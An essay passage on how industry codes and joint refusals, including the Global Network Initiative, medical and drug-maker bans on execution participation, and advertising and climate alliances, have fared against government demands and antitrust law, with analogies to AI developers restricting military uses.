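Independent assessors already examine how some internet companies respond to governments, though secrecy also limits what they can see. They report to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors launched in 2008. Its member companies promise to protect users' privacy and free expression when a government demands data or censorship. GNI exists to help companies resist government demands, unlike the film, comics and chemical codes, which gave officials the restraint they wanted.

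### Shi Tao and the hearings in Congress

In April 2004 Shi Tao, a newspaper journalist in Changsha, China, used his Yahoo email account to tell an overseas website how the Communist Party wanted the press to handle the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. State security officers gave Yahoo's Beijing office a written demand for details of the account, and Yahoo complied. A court convicted Shi of leaking state secrets, citing Yahoo's information in its verdict. He served more than eight years of a ten-year prison sentence.

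At a congressional hearing in February 2006, Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, said the company had not known what the Chinese authorities were investigating. The following year, a human rights group published the Chinese order, which mentioned the illegal supply of state secrets to foreigners. That November, Representative Tom Lantos called Callahan back with Yahoo's chief executive, Jerry Yang, and told them they were technological and financial giants but moral "pygmies". A week later, Yahoo settled a lawsuit with the families of Shi and another jailed writer.

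A bill then before Congress, which never passed, would have stopped American companies from storing personal data in countries that censored the internet. GNI came out of more than two years of talks between companies and their critics. Its founding company members were Google, Microsoft and Yahoo.

A company that followed the GNI code and resisted a Chinese government demand was therefore also doing what the US Congress wanted.

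### What members promise

Under *The GNI Principles*, member companies of the Global Network Initiative should obey the law wherever they operate, and they do not promise to refuse lawful demands. If a local law falls short of international human rights standards, they should "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address" the harm.

The initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* set out how a company should respond to a government demand. The company requires officials to follow their own country's legal procedure and asks for a written order that explains the legal basis and names the agency and the responsible official. It then reads the order as narrowly as it can, for example by handing over data only on users in that country.

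If the demand still looks too broad or unlawful, the company can ask officials to change it, seek help from other authorities or human rights groups, or go to court. It does not have to fight every case, and may consider the cost and its chances of winning. It should also tell users how it handles demands, and when it blocks content for a government, it should say which authority ordered it.

These steps would probably not have saved Shi. Yahoo already had a written order that was valid in China, and a Chinese court was unlikely to overturn it. The guidelines might have helped earlier, because they call for a human rights assessment before a company enters a risky market. When Google opened a Chinese search site in 2006, it left out Gmail so it would have no Chinese users' email to hand over.

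One provision does require refusal. Members must not enter voluntary agreements that make them limit users' privacy or expression in ways that conflict with the principles, and they must end any older agreements that do so within three years. A developer could try to apply this provision to a contract for "any lawful use", because signing one is voluntary. But GNI defines a user as someone "using a publicly available electronic communications service". If an agency tracks a person by running purchased data through an AI model, that person may not be the developer's user. Arguably, Google, a founding member, would have to study the human rights risks of selling such a model to the Pentagon but would not have to refuse the sale.

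### What the assessors find

Assessors review each member every two to three years. According to the initiative's *Assessment Toolkit* (2025), GNI's board, which includes companies and their critics, then decides whether the company is "making a good faith effort" to apply the principles and is improving. Assessors disclose possible conflicts of interest and agree not to take a job with the company afterwards.

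The board cleared all five companies in the second round, in 2015/16, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments*. The initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023) reports that in 2021 and 2022 assessors read thousands of pages, interviewed 114 people and examined 88 cases at 11 companies, and that the board cleared all 11.

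That works out to eight cases per company, while Google receives more than 100,000 government requests for user data every six months. Eight well-chosen cases can show whether a company follows its procedures, but not how often. Outsiders learn even less, because GNI combines the cases it publishes and makes some anonymous. GNI says this protects companies' ability to keep resisting government demands. That is plausible, since a government might punish a company that publicized its refusals.

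GNI completed assessments of Google, Meta, MTN, Verizon, Wikimedia and Zoom in 2025. The findings in *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (2026) mostly concern procedure. Verizon has lawyers review high-risk demands for human rights problems. The board advised Zoom to create a human rights team under a senior manager, and Wikimedia to write down standard procedures for government demands. MTN, a South African telephone company, needed to simplify its human rights handbook for local staff. Such changes can matter a great deal when police visit a local office, but the findings do not show how many demands the companies defeated.

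### Yahoo's secret case

In November 2007, the month Lantos criticised Yahoo for obeying China, the US government began ordering the company to help monitor users abroad without individual warrants. Yahoo refused, arguing in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, that the orders violated the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches.

The court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. According to court papers released in 2014, the government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Four weeks of refusal would have cost Yahoo about $26 million, and eight weeks about $446 million. Yahoo began to comply in May while it appealed, and it lost the appeal in August, two months before GNI launched.

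Yahoo had done much of what the guidelines recommend, but it could not tell anyone. The appeals court left the company's name out of the ruling it published in January 2009. Other companies could read that someone had fought and lost, but they could not ask Yahoo what it had argued or coordinate a challenge with it. Companies that share a standard need to know which of them have resisted government demands and which have complied, and a secrecy order can prevent them from finding out.

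### The 2013 disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about its surveillance, including PRISM, a programme that collected data from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and other companies. GNI's members had spent five years discussing government demands, but the law had kept the companies from describing some of the most important ones.

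That July, GNI joined a coalition of companies and advocates in asking the US government for more transparency. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and GNI member since 2008, resigned in October. It said it could no longer sign joint statements knowing that the government had blocked the companies from sharing crucial information. GNI's confidential talks had depended on companies being frank about the limits they faced in protecting users. EFF also doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover what governments secretly did to company systems.

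EFF's objection applies even to a company that sincerely wants to cooperate, and EFF did not accuse the companies of lying to it. This makes the problem harder to fix with better rules or stricter assessors than dishonesty would be. A shared AI standard would have the same problem with classified contracts, because a developer might be unable to tell the other members that it had loosened a restriction.

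Several of the companies went to court for permission to publish how many national security orders they received, and in January 2014 the government let them report the numbers in broad ranges. Four GNI members also signed a letter urging the Senate to reform surveillance, and in 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Snowden's leaks probably contributed far more to these changes than GNI did. The companies had known about their own orders for years, but could not campaign openly against them until someone else illegally revealed them.

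### Qwest's lone refusal

Qwest, a telephone company that served 14 western states, refused an NSA request before GNI existed. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agency had asked the big telephone companies for their customers' calling records without a court order. A lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, confirmed the refusal and said the agency had shown no warrant or other legal authority. The newspaper also reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had agreed, but later said it could not confirm that Verizon and BellSouth had contracts to supply records in bulk.

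Whether Qwest lost government work because of its refusal is disputed. Nacchio claimed in court papers that the NSA first approached him in February 2001, months before the attacks, and that Qwest lost classified work after he turned the agency down. But he made this claim while defending himself against insider trading charges. Prosecutors accused him of selling about $101 million of shares while knowing that Qwest would miss its financial targets, and he answered that he had expected secret government contracts to make up the difference. The judge kept most of the classified evidence out of the trial, and in 2007 the jury convicted him on 19 of 42 counts. The government may have retaliated against Qwest, but the claim comes mainly from Nacchio, who needed it for his defence, and no jury ever weighed it.

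The government could partly work around Qwest's refusal. A call between two telephone networks can leave records with both companies, so a cooperative rival could supply some of what Qwest withheld. But only Yahoo had the emails the government wanted from it, and the government took the company to court. AI developers are closer to Qwest's position when rival models can do the same work. If a shared standard removed those alternatives, they would be closer to Yahoo's.

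### Apple withdraws a feature from Britain

In 2025, the British government served Apple with a secret technical capability notice, an order to keep the ability to help investigators. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature stores encryption keys only on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read their iCloud backups even under a court order. Apple responded to the notice that February by withdrawing the feature from Britain instead of building a way around its encryption.

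For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 19, 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, rejected the claim that confirming it would harm national security. Apple could then explain why it had withdrawn the feature (Six Colors, *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand*, 2026). The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is likely in the first half of 2027 (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

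Apple's response protected most of its customers, and as of November 2026 people outside Britain could still turn the feature on. But new British users have to rely on ordinary iCloud backups, which Apple can open if it receives a lawful request. The British government therefore got much of what it wanted within Britain, although Apple never agreed to build a back door.

The US government seems to have helped Apple more than other companies did. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand because it threatened Americans' data. In October the press reported a second notice, limited to British users. Its contents are still secret, so outsiders cannot confirm how far Britain backed down. Washington might similarly help an AI developer resist a foreign government, but a developer resisting the Pentagon could hardly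 expect such help from abroad.

### Has the code changed outcomes?

GNI has kept growing. It reported 125 members in *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026), most of them groups and individuals rather than companies. On November 16, 2026, it admitted AppLogic Networks, a network equipment company formerly called Sandvine. The US Commerce Department had put Sandvine on a trade blacklist in 2024 because Egypt used its equipment to censor the internet, and removed it after the company promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries. Sandvine gave up those government customers because Washington punished it for serving them, whereas the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting the military's use of its AI.

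The clearest refusals owe little to GNI. Qwest and Yahoo resisted before it existed, and Apple is not among the companies that GNI assessed in 2021–22 or 2025. These cases may understate GNI's effect, because members' own refusals may be hidden in confidential reports. A company that insists on a written order may also deter an official who has no legal authority, without the public hearing about it. Still, GNI accepts that principled companies and coordinated advocacy "may not lead to on-the-ground improvements" in what governments demand. Based on the public evidence, GNI seems to have mainly changed how companies handle demands and what they disclose.

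Some of the most reliable protection came from product design. Apple could not hand over keys it did not have, and Google could not hand over Chinese email it did not host. In GNI's recent discussion of AI, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly said that governments can obtain only the chatbot conversations that companies collect and keep (Abdalla, 2026, *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*). Keeping less data helps a developer protect its users' data, but it does not stop a government from using a model it has already bought.

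AI developers could still borrow GNI's procedures. They could all agree to require a written request from a named official, with its legal basis stated, before loosening a restriction, and to publish the number of such requests each year. This would have added little in Anthropic's dispute, because Hegseth made his demand publicly. It would be more useful against quiet requests, such as those the Pentagon can now make to Google to adjust its safety settings. Each developer would still decide alone whether to grant a request.

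## Doctors, drugmakers and executions

The Global Network Initiative leaves each company to decide whether to refuse a government, but American doctors and drug companies have gone further over the death penalty. Many US states execute prisoners by lethal injection, which requires drugs and people who can inject them. Medical associations forbid doctors to help, and by 2016 every major manufacturer of the drugs had tried to prevent their use in executions. This is the closest precedent for an AI developer that sells a government its model but bans one lawful use, because executions are legal and the same states buy medicines for many other purposes.

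### The medical codes

In 1980, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, first banned doctors from participating in executions, according to American Medical News (2004). The AMA's current text, *Capital punishment*, leaves opinions about the death penalty to each person's conscience, but says that a doctor "must not participate in a legally authorized execution". Participation includes choosing injection sites, starting intravenous lines, preparing drugs, monitoring vital signs and giving technical advice. A doctor may certify a death once somebody else has declared it, and may give a prisoner a sedative beforehand if the prisoner asks for one.

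Doctors who support the death penalty can accept this rule because it concerns their own work, not the state's right to punish. AI developers could word a shared ban the same way. They could agree not to supply models for autonomous weapons even if they disagree about a particular war.

The AMA can expel a member but cannot stop a doctor from practising. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body that certifies specialists, added a heavier penalty. Its *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014) explains that the board adopted the AMA's definition of participation and may revoke the certificate of an anaesthesiologist who takes part in a lethal injection. Two ethicists objected in The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011) that a medical association may expel members over executions, but a certifying body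 goes too far by decertifying them.

However, a state needs only one or two willing people. Many states employed doctors in executions despite the AMA's ban, according to *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions*.

### North Carolina's medical board

State medical boards have more power over doctors than either organisation, because they issue the licences. In January 2007 North Carolina's board said it might discipline any doctor who did anything that "facilitates the execution". A 1909 law required a doctor to be present, so the board allowed doctors to attend but not to monitor the prisoner or advise the staff. No other state board had such a policy, according to American Medical News' *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009).

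On February 6 the governor and other senior officials approved a new execution protocol that required a doctor to monitor the prisoner's vital functions, which the board had just forbidden. A month later the corrections department told a judge it could not find a doctor willing to risk discipline. The judge called off the execution of Allen Holman three days before it was due, and the department sued the board the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board*.

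In May 2009 the North Carolina Supreme Court ruled four to three that the state medical board could not punish doctors for a role in executions that the law required. Justice Edward Brady wrote that the law expected a doctor to act in some professional capacity, and that it was "simply illogical" to let the doctor only occupy space. In dissent, Justice Robin Hudson argued that the legislature had given the board its authority and only the legislature should change it, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Board's Ban on Doctor Participation*.

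The state could override this code fairly easily because the state had created the board that enforced it. A private standard is harder for a state to override. The AMA said the ruling did not affect its own policy, and the American Board of Anesthesiology adopted its penalty nine months later. The court also removed the penalty only for doctors who were willing to take part, and did not order any doctor to do so. If a court struck down the penalties in a shared AI standard, each developer could still refuse a government contract on its own, but the others could no longer punish a developer that accepted one.

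The board's policy delayed executions for a while, though it was not the only obstacle. The UNC School of Government describes two other disputes at the time, over whether lethal injection was constitutional and whether officials had properly approved the new protocol. North Carolina did not resume executions after the ruling, for reasons that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse calls unrelated to the case. Deborah Denno, a law professor at Fordham University, expected the decision to discourage other medical boards from trying the same thing.

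### Hospira gives up an anaesthetic

States had less power over drugs, because a few private companies made them, some of them abroad. Until about 2010, most lethal injections began with the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, followed by a drug that paralyses the prisoner and one that stops the heart. Abbott Laboratories asked prisons in 2001 not to use its brand of thiopental, according to *Exposing the myth of the “humane” execution* by Reprieve, a group that campaigns against the death penalty. Hospira, which later made the drug, also objected, but prisons kept using it.

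By 2010 Hospira was the only American manufacturer of thiopental. It had trouble getting a raw material and planned to move production to a factory near Milan, but Italian authorities wanted an assurance that the drug would not reach executioners. Hospira could not promise that, and in January 2011 it stopped making the drug altogether. A spokesman said the company could not risk being "held liable by the Italian authorities", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Maker of anesthetic used in executions is discontinuing drug* (2011). Hospira had disapproved of executions before, but it acted only in response to a foreign government's demand.

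Patients lost the drug as well. The American Society of Anesthesiologists complained in its *ASA Statement on Sodium Thiopental's Removal From the Market* that thiopental was still a first choice for some elderly, heart and obstetric patients.

The states quickly found other drugs and suppliers. Oklahoma had already executed two men with pentobarbital, a drug vets use to put animals down, and Ohio announced it would use pentobarbital alone. The Death Penalty Information Center reported that Nebraska bought thiopental from India. California bought enough thiopental for about 90 executions from a British distributor before Britain banned its export.

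### Contracts that barred sales to prisons

Lundbeck, a Danish company, made the pentobarbital that Oklahoma used. At first it objected in a letter to the state but said that "from a legal perspective, we can't control that", according to Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*. In June 2011 more than 60 doctors published an open letter urging Lundbeck to act, and within a month Lundbeck restricted distribution to keep the drug away from prisons. The restrictions stayed in place after it sold the product to Akorn, an American company, that December, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Lethal Injection*.

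The European Union tightened its export rules the same month. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1352/2011* (2011) put thiopental, pentobarbital and similar anaesthetics under export control. Exporters had to give assurances that nobody would use the drugs in executions, as DW's *Capital punishment* (2011) explained. Hospitals needed the drugs, so the Commission did not ban exports completely. It wanted "uniform conditions" for all exporters, which meant that a company refusing to supply executioners would not lose the sale to a European competitor. Carreau's *European Union tightens rules on export of death drug* (2012) reported that Reprieve wanted a rule covering every drug. Such a rule would have applied to the other drugs that states later switched to.

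Other manufacturers adopted distribution controls over the next few years. Under its policy of May 2016, for example, Pfizer sells seven drugs only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, who must agree not to resell them to prisons for lethal injections. Government buyers must certify that they will use the drugs only to treat patients and will not pass them on. The policy therefore lets state hospitals keep buying the drugs while barring sales for executions.

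These terms closely resemble Anthropic's use restrictions, and they also depend heavily on the customer's honesty after delivery. In 2015 another manufacturer, Mylan, learned that a corrections department had bought its muscle relaxant from a wholesaler, possibly for executions. Mylan wrote several times asking for assurances, got no answer and demanded the drug back.

Pfizer's announcement had little immediate effect, because the company had bought Hospira the year before and Hospira already restricted its drugs. But every federally approved manufacturer of a potential execution drug had now refused to supply it for executions, according to WHYY's *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections*. Pfizer also lost very little in sales, because American states executed only 20 people in 2016. By contrast, Anthropic's refusal put a large contract at risk even before Hegseth threatened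 its other business.

### How far the companies acted together

The manufacturers seem never to have signed a common agreement. They announced their policies one at a time, over more than a decade, and gave different reasons. Roche said it supported a worldwide ban on the death penalty, while Zydus said it was neutral but did not want states to use its products in executions. In 2015 a trade association for compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, said the manufacturers had "unilaterally decided to stop selling" their drugs for executions.

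The drugmakers did influence one another. Reprieve advised companies on how to restrict sales, and each new refusal drew more attention to the suppliers that remained. When Akorn announced new controls on two other drugs in 2015, it said it wanted "to align with industry standards", although no industry body appears to have written any. McKesson, a large wholesaler, carried out several manufacturers' restrictions. By 2016 the companies had something close to a shared standard. They had not negotiated it, which made it harder to accuse them of running a cartel.

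Gibson and Lain (2015) argue in *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace* that European governments mattered more than the industry's own norms. Those governments had tried for decades to promote abolition through international law, and had more success by withholding drugs. This explanation fits Hospira's exit well, but it fits Pfizer's policy less well, because Pfizer restricted drugs such as midazolam and potassium chloride that the 2011 European rule did not cover. European pressure may have started the refusals, but by the time of Pfizer's policy, American companies were also joining to protect their reputations.

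Manufacturers did more to obstruct executions than doctors, even though doctors had a written code with penalties. A few companies controlled each drug and could bind their wholesalers by contract, while a state could look for a willing doctor among hundreds of thousands. AI developers are closer to the manufacturers in number, but no foreign government has pressed them to restrict how their products are used, as Italy did when it demanded that a manufacturer keep its drug out of executions.

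### How the states got around the refusals

Some states turned to compounding pharmacies, whose products do not go through federal drug approval. The pharmacies' trade association discouraged its members from supplying drugs for executions but did not forbid it. Many states also passed laws that hide suppliers' names, so campaigners and customers cannot pressure those suppliers.

South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and 2024, largely because it could not get lethal injection drugs. After legislators made suppliers' identities secret in 2023, officials obtained pentobarbital within months, and executions resumed in September 2024. A company that fears for its reputation may still sell to a government if nobody will find out, and classified contracts could hide AI developers' sales in the same way.

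Other states changed drugs. Missouri planned to use propofol, a common hospital anaesthetic, until the European Union considered restricting its export in 2013. Export limits would have affected American surgery as well as executions, so the governor postponed the execution of Allen Nicklasson in October. Missouri then bought pentobarbital from a compounding pharmacy and executed him in December. Florida adopted the anaesthetic etomidate in 2017. Janssen, which had created etomidate, objected, but it no longer made the drug and so could not withhold supplies.

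Alabama went further and stopped relying on injections alone. *Lethal Injection Then and Now* (Lain, 2026) reports that after several failed injections, the state announced in 2023 that it would use nitrogen gas, and that it carried out the world's first nitrogen execution in January 2024. This method does not require a restricted drug or someone who can find a vein.

### Delay and prevention

State and federal executions fell from 98 in 1999 to 52 in 2009, before Hospira left the market, so the drug restrictions cannot explain the whole decline. They fell further, from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, and then ranged from 22 to 25 a year through 2019. They dropped to 17 in 2020 and 11 in 2021, partly because of the pandemic, before rising to 25 in 2024 and 47 in 2025.

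Miller and Mesa's *Map of States With Most Executions* (2026) counts 153 executions from the start of 2022 to November 19, 2026, of which 39 took place in 2026. Florida carried out 20 of those 39, a state record, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year* (2026). In August, the Center's *Florida's Outlier Status* (2026) reported that executions outside Florida were declining.

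Florida's rise in executions had little to do with the drug companies. The state executed 47 people between 2016 and mid-August 2026, 32 of them after the start of 2025 (Lotz, 2026, *America is seeing an uptick in executions*). Florida had found a usable drug years earlier, so the rise probably came from officials who wanted more executions.

In other states the refusals had longer effects. The law professor Eric Berger wrote that executions had "ground to a halt in numerous states", often because of problems with lethal injection, even though the Supreme Court lets states do largely what they want. Ohio paused executions in 2019 over concerns that its method caused torturous deaths. A delay of several years can become permanent for a prisoner if a court overturns the sentence, the state abolishes the death penalty or the prisoner dies of another cause. The national figures do not show how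 often delays became permanent.

The refusals delayed many executions and probably prevented some, but they did not stop states determined to find another method. A joint refusal by AI developers might also do little more than delay a disputed use. The delay could still be valuable if Congress used it to decide whether to allow that use, though substitutes for a model may appear much faster than substitutes for a drug did.

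### Did the substitutes make executions worse?

Critics argue that the restrictions changed how prisoners died but did not save them. Riley, in *Navigating the new era of assisted suicide and execution drugs*, writes that states turned to "unregulated and dangerous alternatives", and that patients seeking a legal assisted death had to do the same. Even Reprieve says that the controls led some states to experiment with new drug combinations. Arizona gave Joseph Wood 15 doses of one such combination in 2014. Oklahoma injected a prisoner with the wrong drug in 2015, and in 2017 Arkansas planned seven executions in 11 days because its supply was about to expire.

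Lain replies that lethal injection was never humane. She cites a 2020 study in which 84 percent of autopsies after lethal injections showed acute pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs, which she compares to drowning. Many failures are also unrelated to the choice of drug. In September 2026, Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in Tennessee, and her lawyers say the drug probably pooled in her arms instead of entering her bloodstream. In November of that year, Texas staff struggled to find a vein in a 70-year-old prisoner. But these problems do not excuse the experimental drug combinations, and some prisoners probably suffered more because the usual drugs were unavailable.

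Lain also argues that the failures have helped opponents of the death penalty by making executions harder to ignore. After Pike's failed execution, a Gallup poll found support for the death penalty at 49 percent, the lowest since 1971. One poll cannot show that the drug restrictions changed anyone's mind, and it is uncomfortable to defend the companies' policy by citing a benefit that comes from prisoners' suffering.

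The objection applies more to Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons than to its ban on mass surveillance. If a refusal led the Pentagon to use a less reliable model, the weapons could kill more people by mistake. A worse model would also misidentify more people in surveillance, but it might make watching the whole population less practical.

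## Advertising and climate alliances: shared standards attacked as cartels

Advertisers, insurers and banks each formed an alliance with written standards, which the drug manufacturers had not done. American politicians accused all three alliances of breaking antitrust law. No court found that they had, but all three closed between April 2024 and October 2025.

### Common rules for advertisers

The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade group that Steptoe says represents roughly 90 percent of global advertising spending, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. Big brands did not want their ads to appear beside terrorist videos or hate speech, and each online platform defined such material differently. GARM wrote common definitions that set a "floor" of content no advertiser should support and a scale of risk for sensitive content above it. Each advertiser still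 decided where to spend its money.

In July 2024 Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report alleging that GARM had helped advertisers boycott Twitter, a podcast and certain news outlets. The committee called executives from Unilever and the advertising company GroupM to a hearing, *Collusion in the Global Alliance for Responsible Media* (2024). Committee Democrats replied that the Republicans had cherry-picked documents, and that advertisers had reason to avoid Twitter without conspiring because its owner, Elon Musk, had publicly sworn at them.

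Twitter was a founding member of GARM and rejoined as X before turning against the alliance, according to MediaPost's *House Judiciary Report Alleges GARM Colluded With Foreign Governments*. On August 6, X sued the federation and several advertisers over a boycott that it said had cost it billions of dollars. Webster's (2024) *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* reported that GARM halted its activities two days later because it could not afford to fight the lawsuit.

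The advertisers eventually won when Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case against the federation and companies such as Mars, CVS Health and Colgate-Palmolive on March 26, 2026, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). She held that X had not shown an "antitrust injury", meaning harm caused by weaker competition and not just lost sales. Even if the advertisers had meant to help rival social networks, X had not shown that they enabled those rivals to corner the market (MLex's *X Corp. sees US antitrust claims against advertisers dismissed* (2026)). TechSpot quotes her as having "no qualm" about ending the case permanently. The same court dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble but left it free to try again.

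By the time Boyle ruled, GARM had been closed for 19 months. A lawsuit that fails can still end a shared standard if the standards body cannot pay its lawyers. The leading AI developers could afford a long case, but they would have to commit in advance to paying for their standards body's defence as well as their own.

### A condition on a merger

The FTC could put pressure on the advertising industry without winning a lawsuit because Omnicom, one of the largest agencies, wanted clearance in 2025 to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion. The merger would create the world's largest buyer of advertising space. The FTC alleged that agencies had coordinated, partly through industry associations, on which websites to avoid. According to the American Action Forum, the FTC named GARM as one of the channels for this coordination.

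Omnicom settled and promised to cooperate with FTC investigations and not to enter any agreement that would steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoints (FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, 2025). The September 2025 final order also covers viewpoints about the "veracity of news reporting" (MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*). Advertisers can still tell Omnicom to avoid a particular publisher, but the instruction must be "express and individualized" (FTC, 2025).

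The FTC never had to prove its allegations, because Omnicom had more to gain from completing the merger than from defending GARM's approach. AI developers also buy other companies. An administration that disliked a joint ban on surveillance could require a developer to withdraw from the ban as a condition of approving an acquisition, and the other members would have no say.

### Insurers and banks

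The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance began in 2021 under the United Nations. Its members promised to bring the emissions linked to the businesses they insured down to net zero by 2050. In March 2023 Munich Re, a founding member, left and cited antitrust risk. In May, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the members, questioned whether their commitments were lawful and asked for documents. AXA, Allianz and Swiss Re left within two weeks. In July the alliance stopped requiring members to set targets, but the United Nations still replaced it in April 2024 with a discussion forum with no member commitments.

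The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which also began in 2021, lasted longer. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). In October 2022, nineteen attorneys general began investigating the six largest American banks over their membership, but all six stayed for another two years. They left between December 2024 and January 2025, just after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Antitrust threats alone were therefore probably not enough to make them leave. The banks also faced a hostile new administration and states such as Texas, which since 2021 had refused business to financial companies that it said were boycotting the oil industry.

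In 2025 the Net-Zero Banking Alliance dropped its requirement that banks align their lending with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. portfolio institutional's *NZBA calls it a day with the end of operations* (2025) reports that this made the alliance almost irrelevant and contributed to further departures, including the Dutch bank Triodos. The change was meant to keep nervous members, but it also lost the alliance support among banks that wanted a strict standard. In October the remaining members voted to close it, amid claims by US lawmakers that membership broke antitrust law (Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025)). Its guidance stayed public, so any bank can still follow it alone.

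Many of the banks kept their own climate targets after they left their alliances. In early 2025, five of the six largest American banks still had internal targets, with Wells Fargo the only exception, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. But that October, researchers at the London School of Economics found that banks worldwide had made "little progress or weakened action" (TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025)). A company can keep a policy after its alliance collapses, but it no longer has fellow members to hold it to that policy.

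### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so a plaintiff first has to show an agreement. A company acting alone may generally refuse a customer, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 therefore raised no problem under Section 1.

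*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge agreements between companies in two ways. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreed limits on output, as illegal per se, meaning the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A private plaintiff that wins can collect three times its losses.

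A concerted refusal to deal is an agreement among competitors not to sell to a customer, or to sell only on common terms. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. Their guild inspected shops, held hearings and fined its own members. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild despite the designers' argument that copying was wrong. The Court objected that the guild had become an "extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and tribunals. Hegseth made a similar accusation against Anthropic, but the designers, unlike Anthropic, had acted together.

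The Court later limited automatic condemnation, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), mainly to cases where companies with market power cut a competitor off from something it needs. The Pentagon is a customer of AI developers, not a competitor, so a court might well apply the rule of reason to a joint refusal. The developers could then try to justify the refusal, but earlier groups that cited safety or ethics did badly.

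### Safety as a justification

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned the society's code of ethics, which forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument without deciding whether it was right, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public better than agreements among sellers.

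The Court accepted that ethical rules may be lawful if they regulate and promote competition, for example by preventing deception. A ban on autonomous weapons has a different purpose. Developers would argue that competition for a customer's business produces a dangerous result, which is close to what the engineers argued.

A later case is even closer to the dispute over AI. A group of Indiana dentists refused to send X-rays to insurers, who wanted to use them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said that insurers might misread the X-rays and deny patients proper care. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the dentists could not jointly decide that their customers did not need what they asked for. The dentists also argued that insurers were practising dentistry illegally, but the Court answered that competitors may not simply agree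 among themselves to stop a practice, even if it is unlawful. AI developers who believed that the Pentagon's surveillance broke the law would face the same problem.

### When the customer is the government

The Supreme Court considered a joint refusal aimed at a government buyer in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C. regularly defended poor people, and the city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983 they refused new cases until the city raised the fees. The courts could not function without them, and within about two weeks the city agreed to pay $35 an hour.

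The lawyers said they were defending the constitutional right to counsel, and many people agreed that the old fees were too low. The Court still found the boycott illegal per se. Competitors may jointly ask a government to change the law, but these lawyers had withheld their services until it did. That distinction would weaken the legal case for a joint refusal designed to last only until Congress passed a law on AI surveillance. Such a refusal is easier to defend on democratic grounds, but the aim of pressing Congress to act would not protect it from antitrust law.

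AI developers could argue that their motive differs from the lawyers'. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who were demanding equal treatment. The Court later distinguished the lawyers' case because the lawyers wanted higher pay for themselves. Developers who refused to sell surveillance tools would be giving up money. But they would be competing sellers, unlike the Mississippi residents, who were customers.

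### A binding pact

The first design for a shared AI standard is a contract in which developers promise each other not to sell to any government without certain restrictions. Ten Hollywood film distributors that controlled about 60 percent of the market made an agreement similar in form, under which they would supply cinemas only on a standard contract that required arbitration of disputes. In *Paramount Famous Lasky Corp. v. United States* (1930), the Supreme Court held the agreement illegal, although it accepted that the contract might have done some good.

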